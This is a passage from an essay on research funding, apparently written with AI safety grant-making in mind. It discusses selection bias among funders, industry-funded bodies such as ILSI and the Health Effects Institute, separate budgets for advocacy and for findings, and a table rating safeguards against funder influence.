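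Coefficient accepts that other funders can correct its blind spots. It says that it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety work more valuable, and that it is glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some of that work.

Having more funders also increases the chance that someone will back a harmful project. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 41%. This matters more for a project that could cause direct harm than for a misleading study, which other researchers can answer.

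Adding a second funder with the same outlook would do little to reduce selection bias. Suppose another foundation joins the one in the dam example and also awards 20 grants. If each gives 15 of its 20 grants to the more worried engineers, the average estimate stays at 15.5%. If the second foundation instead gives 15 to the less worried engineers, the 40 grants are split evenly between the two groups and the average falls to 11%.

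A second funder with the same cause would help with some kinds of pressure. For example, a grantee who had quarrelled with a programme officer at one foundation could apply to the other. A second funder might not help a grantee with an unwelcome finding, because the finding could disappoint both foundations.

Pooling money from many companies doesn't make research independent if the companies all want similar answers. In the food industry, for example, the International Life Sciences Institute is funded by many companies and describes itself as neutral. *Pushing partnerships* reports that the confectionery maker Mars left at the end of 2018, saying publicly that the institute was involved in "advocacy-led studies". *Are industry-funded charities promoting “advocacy-led studies” or “evidence-based science”?* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) points out that companies which promise openness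 about their research funding often also support charities that fund research and promote policies favourable to industry.

Money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI shares could create several large AI safety funders that all hire from the same small group of experienced grant-makers. The adviser concedes that this would limit the gain in diversity, though he thinks there are plenty of good people elsewhere. A government research council, or a foundation that thought the risk exaggerated, might add more to the range of views with much less money. Either could pay doubters' salaries for years, which prizes and adversarial collaborations don't do.

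### Money for advocacy and money for findings

Donors are entitled to fund what they believe in, and nobody expects an independent panel to choose the staff of a foundation's campaign against a pesticide. There is more reason for a panel to choose the researchers when the foundation pays for an estimate of how many children the pesticide harms, because regulators and parents who don't share its beliefs may rely on the result.

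A foundation could therefore keep two budgets, with different staff. The first would fund advocacy and early, speculative research, and the foundation would choose recipients as it liked. The second would fund research whose findings it wanted other people to rely on, with an independent panel and a duty to publish. Before using a figure from a study funded by the first budget in its campaign, the foundation would pay someone else from the second budget to check it.

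An advocacy group may do best with funders who share its politics, but an estimate is more convincing when people with different politics have paid for it. The Health Effects Institute avoids advocacy altogether. According to Greenbaum, its board worried that if the institute took a position, people would see its later results as mere support for that position.

Some work will be hard to classify, such as a think tank report with both a forecast and a recommendation. A foundation could ask whether it would trust the forecast if its opponents had chosen the researchers in the same way. If not, the forecast belongs in the second budget.

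The ratings in the table are judgements, since only the duty to publish and the Health Effects Institute have much of a track record.

| Safeguard | Choice of question | Selection | Pressure | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring the funder's position | Helps readers allow for it | Helps readers allow for it | No, and may add to it | No |
| Duty to publish all results | No | No | Partly | Yes |
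| Independent panel | Only if it sets the topics | Yes, if the funder doesn't pick the panel | Partly | No |
| Health Effects Institute model | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Long unrestricted grants | Partly | No, and may make it worse | Mostly, until renewal | Partly |
| Limit on one funder's share | No | No | Partly | No |
| Several funders with the same outlook | No | No | Partly | No |
| Several funders with different outlooks | Partly | Partly, across the field | Partly | Partly |
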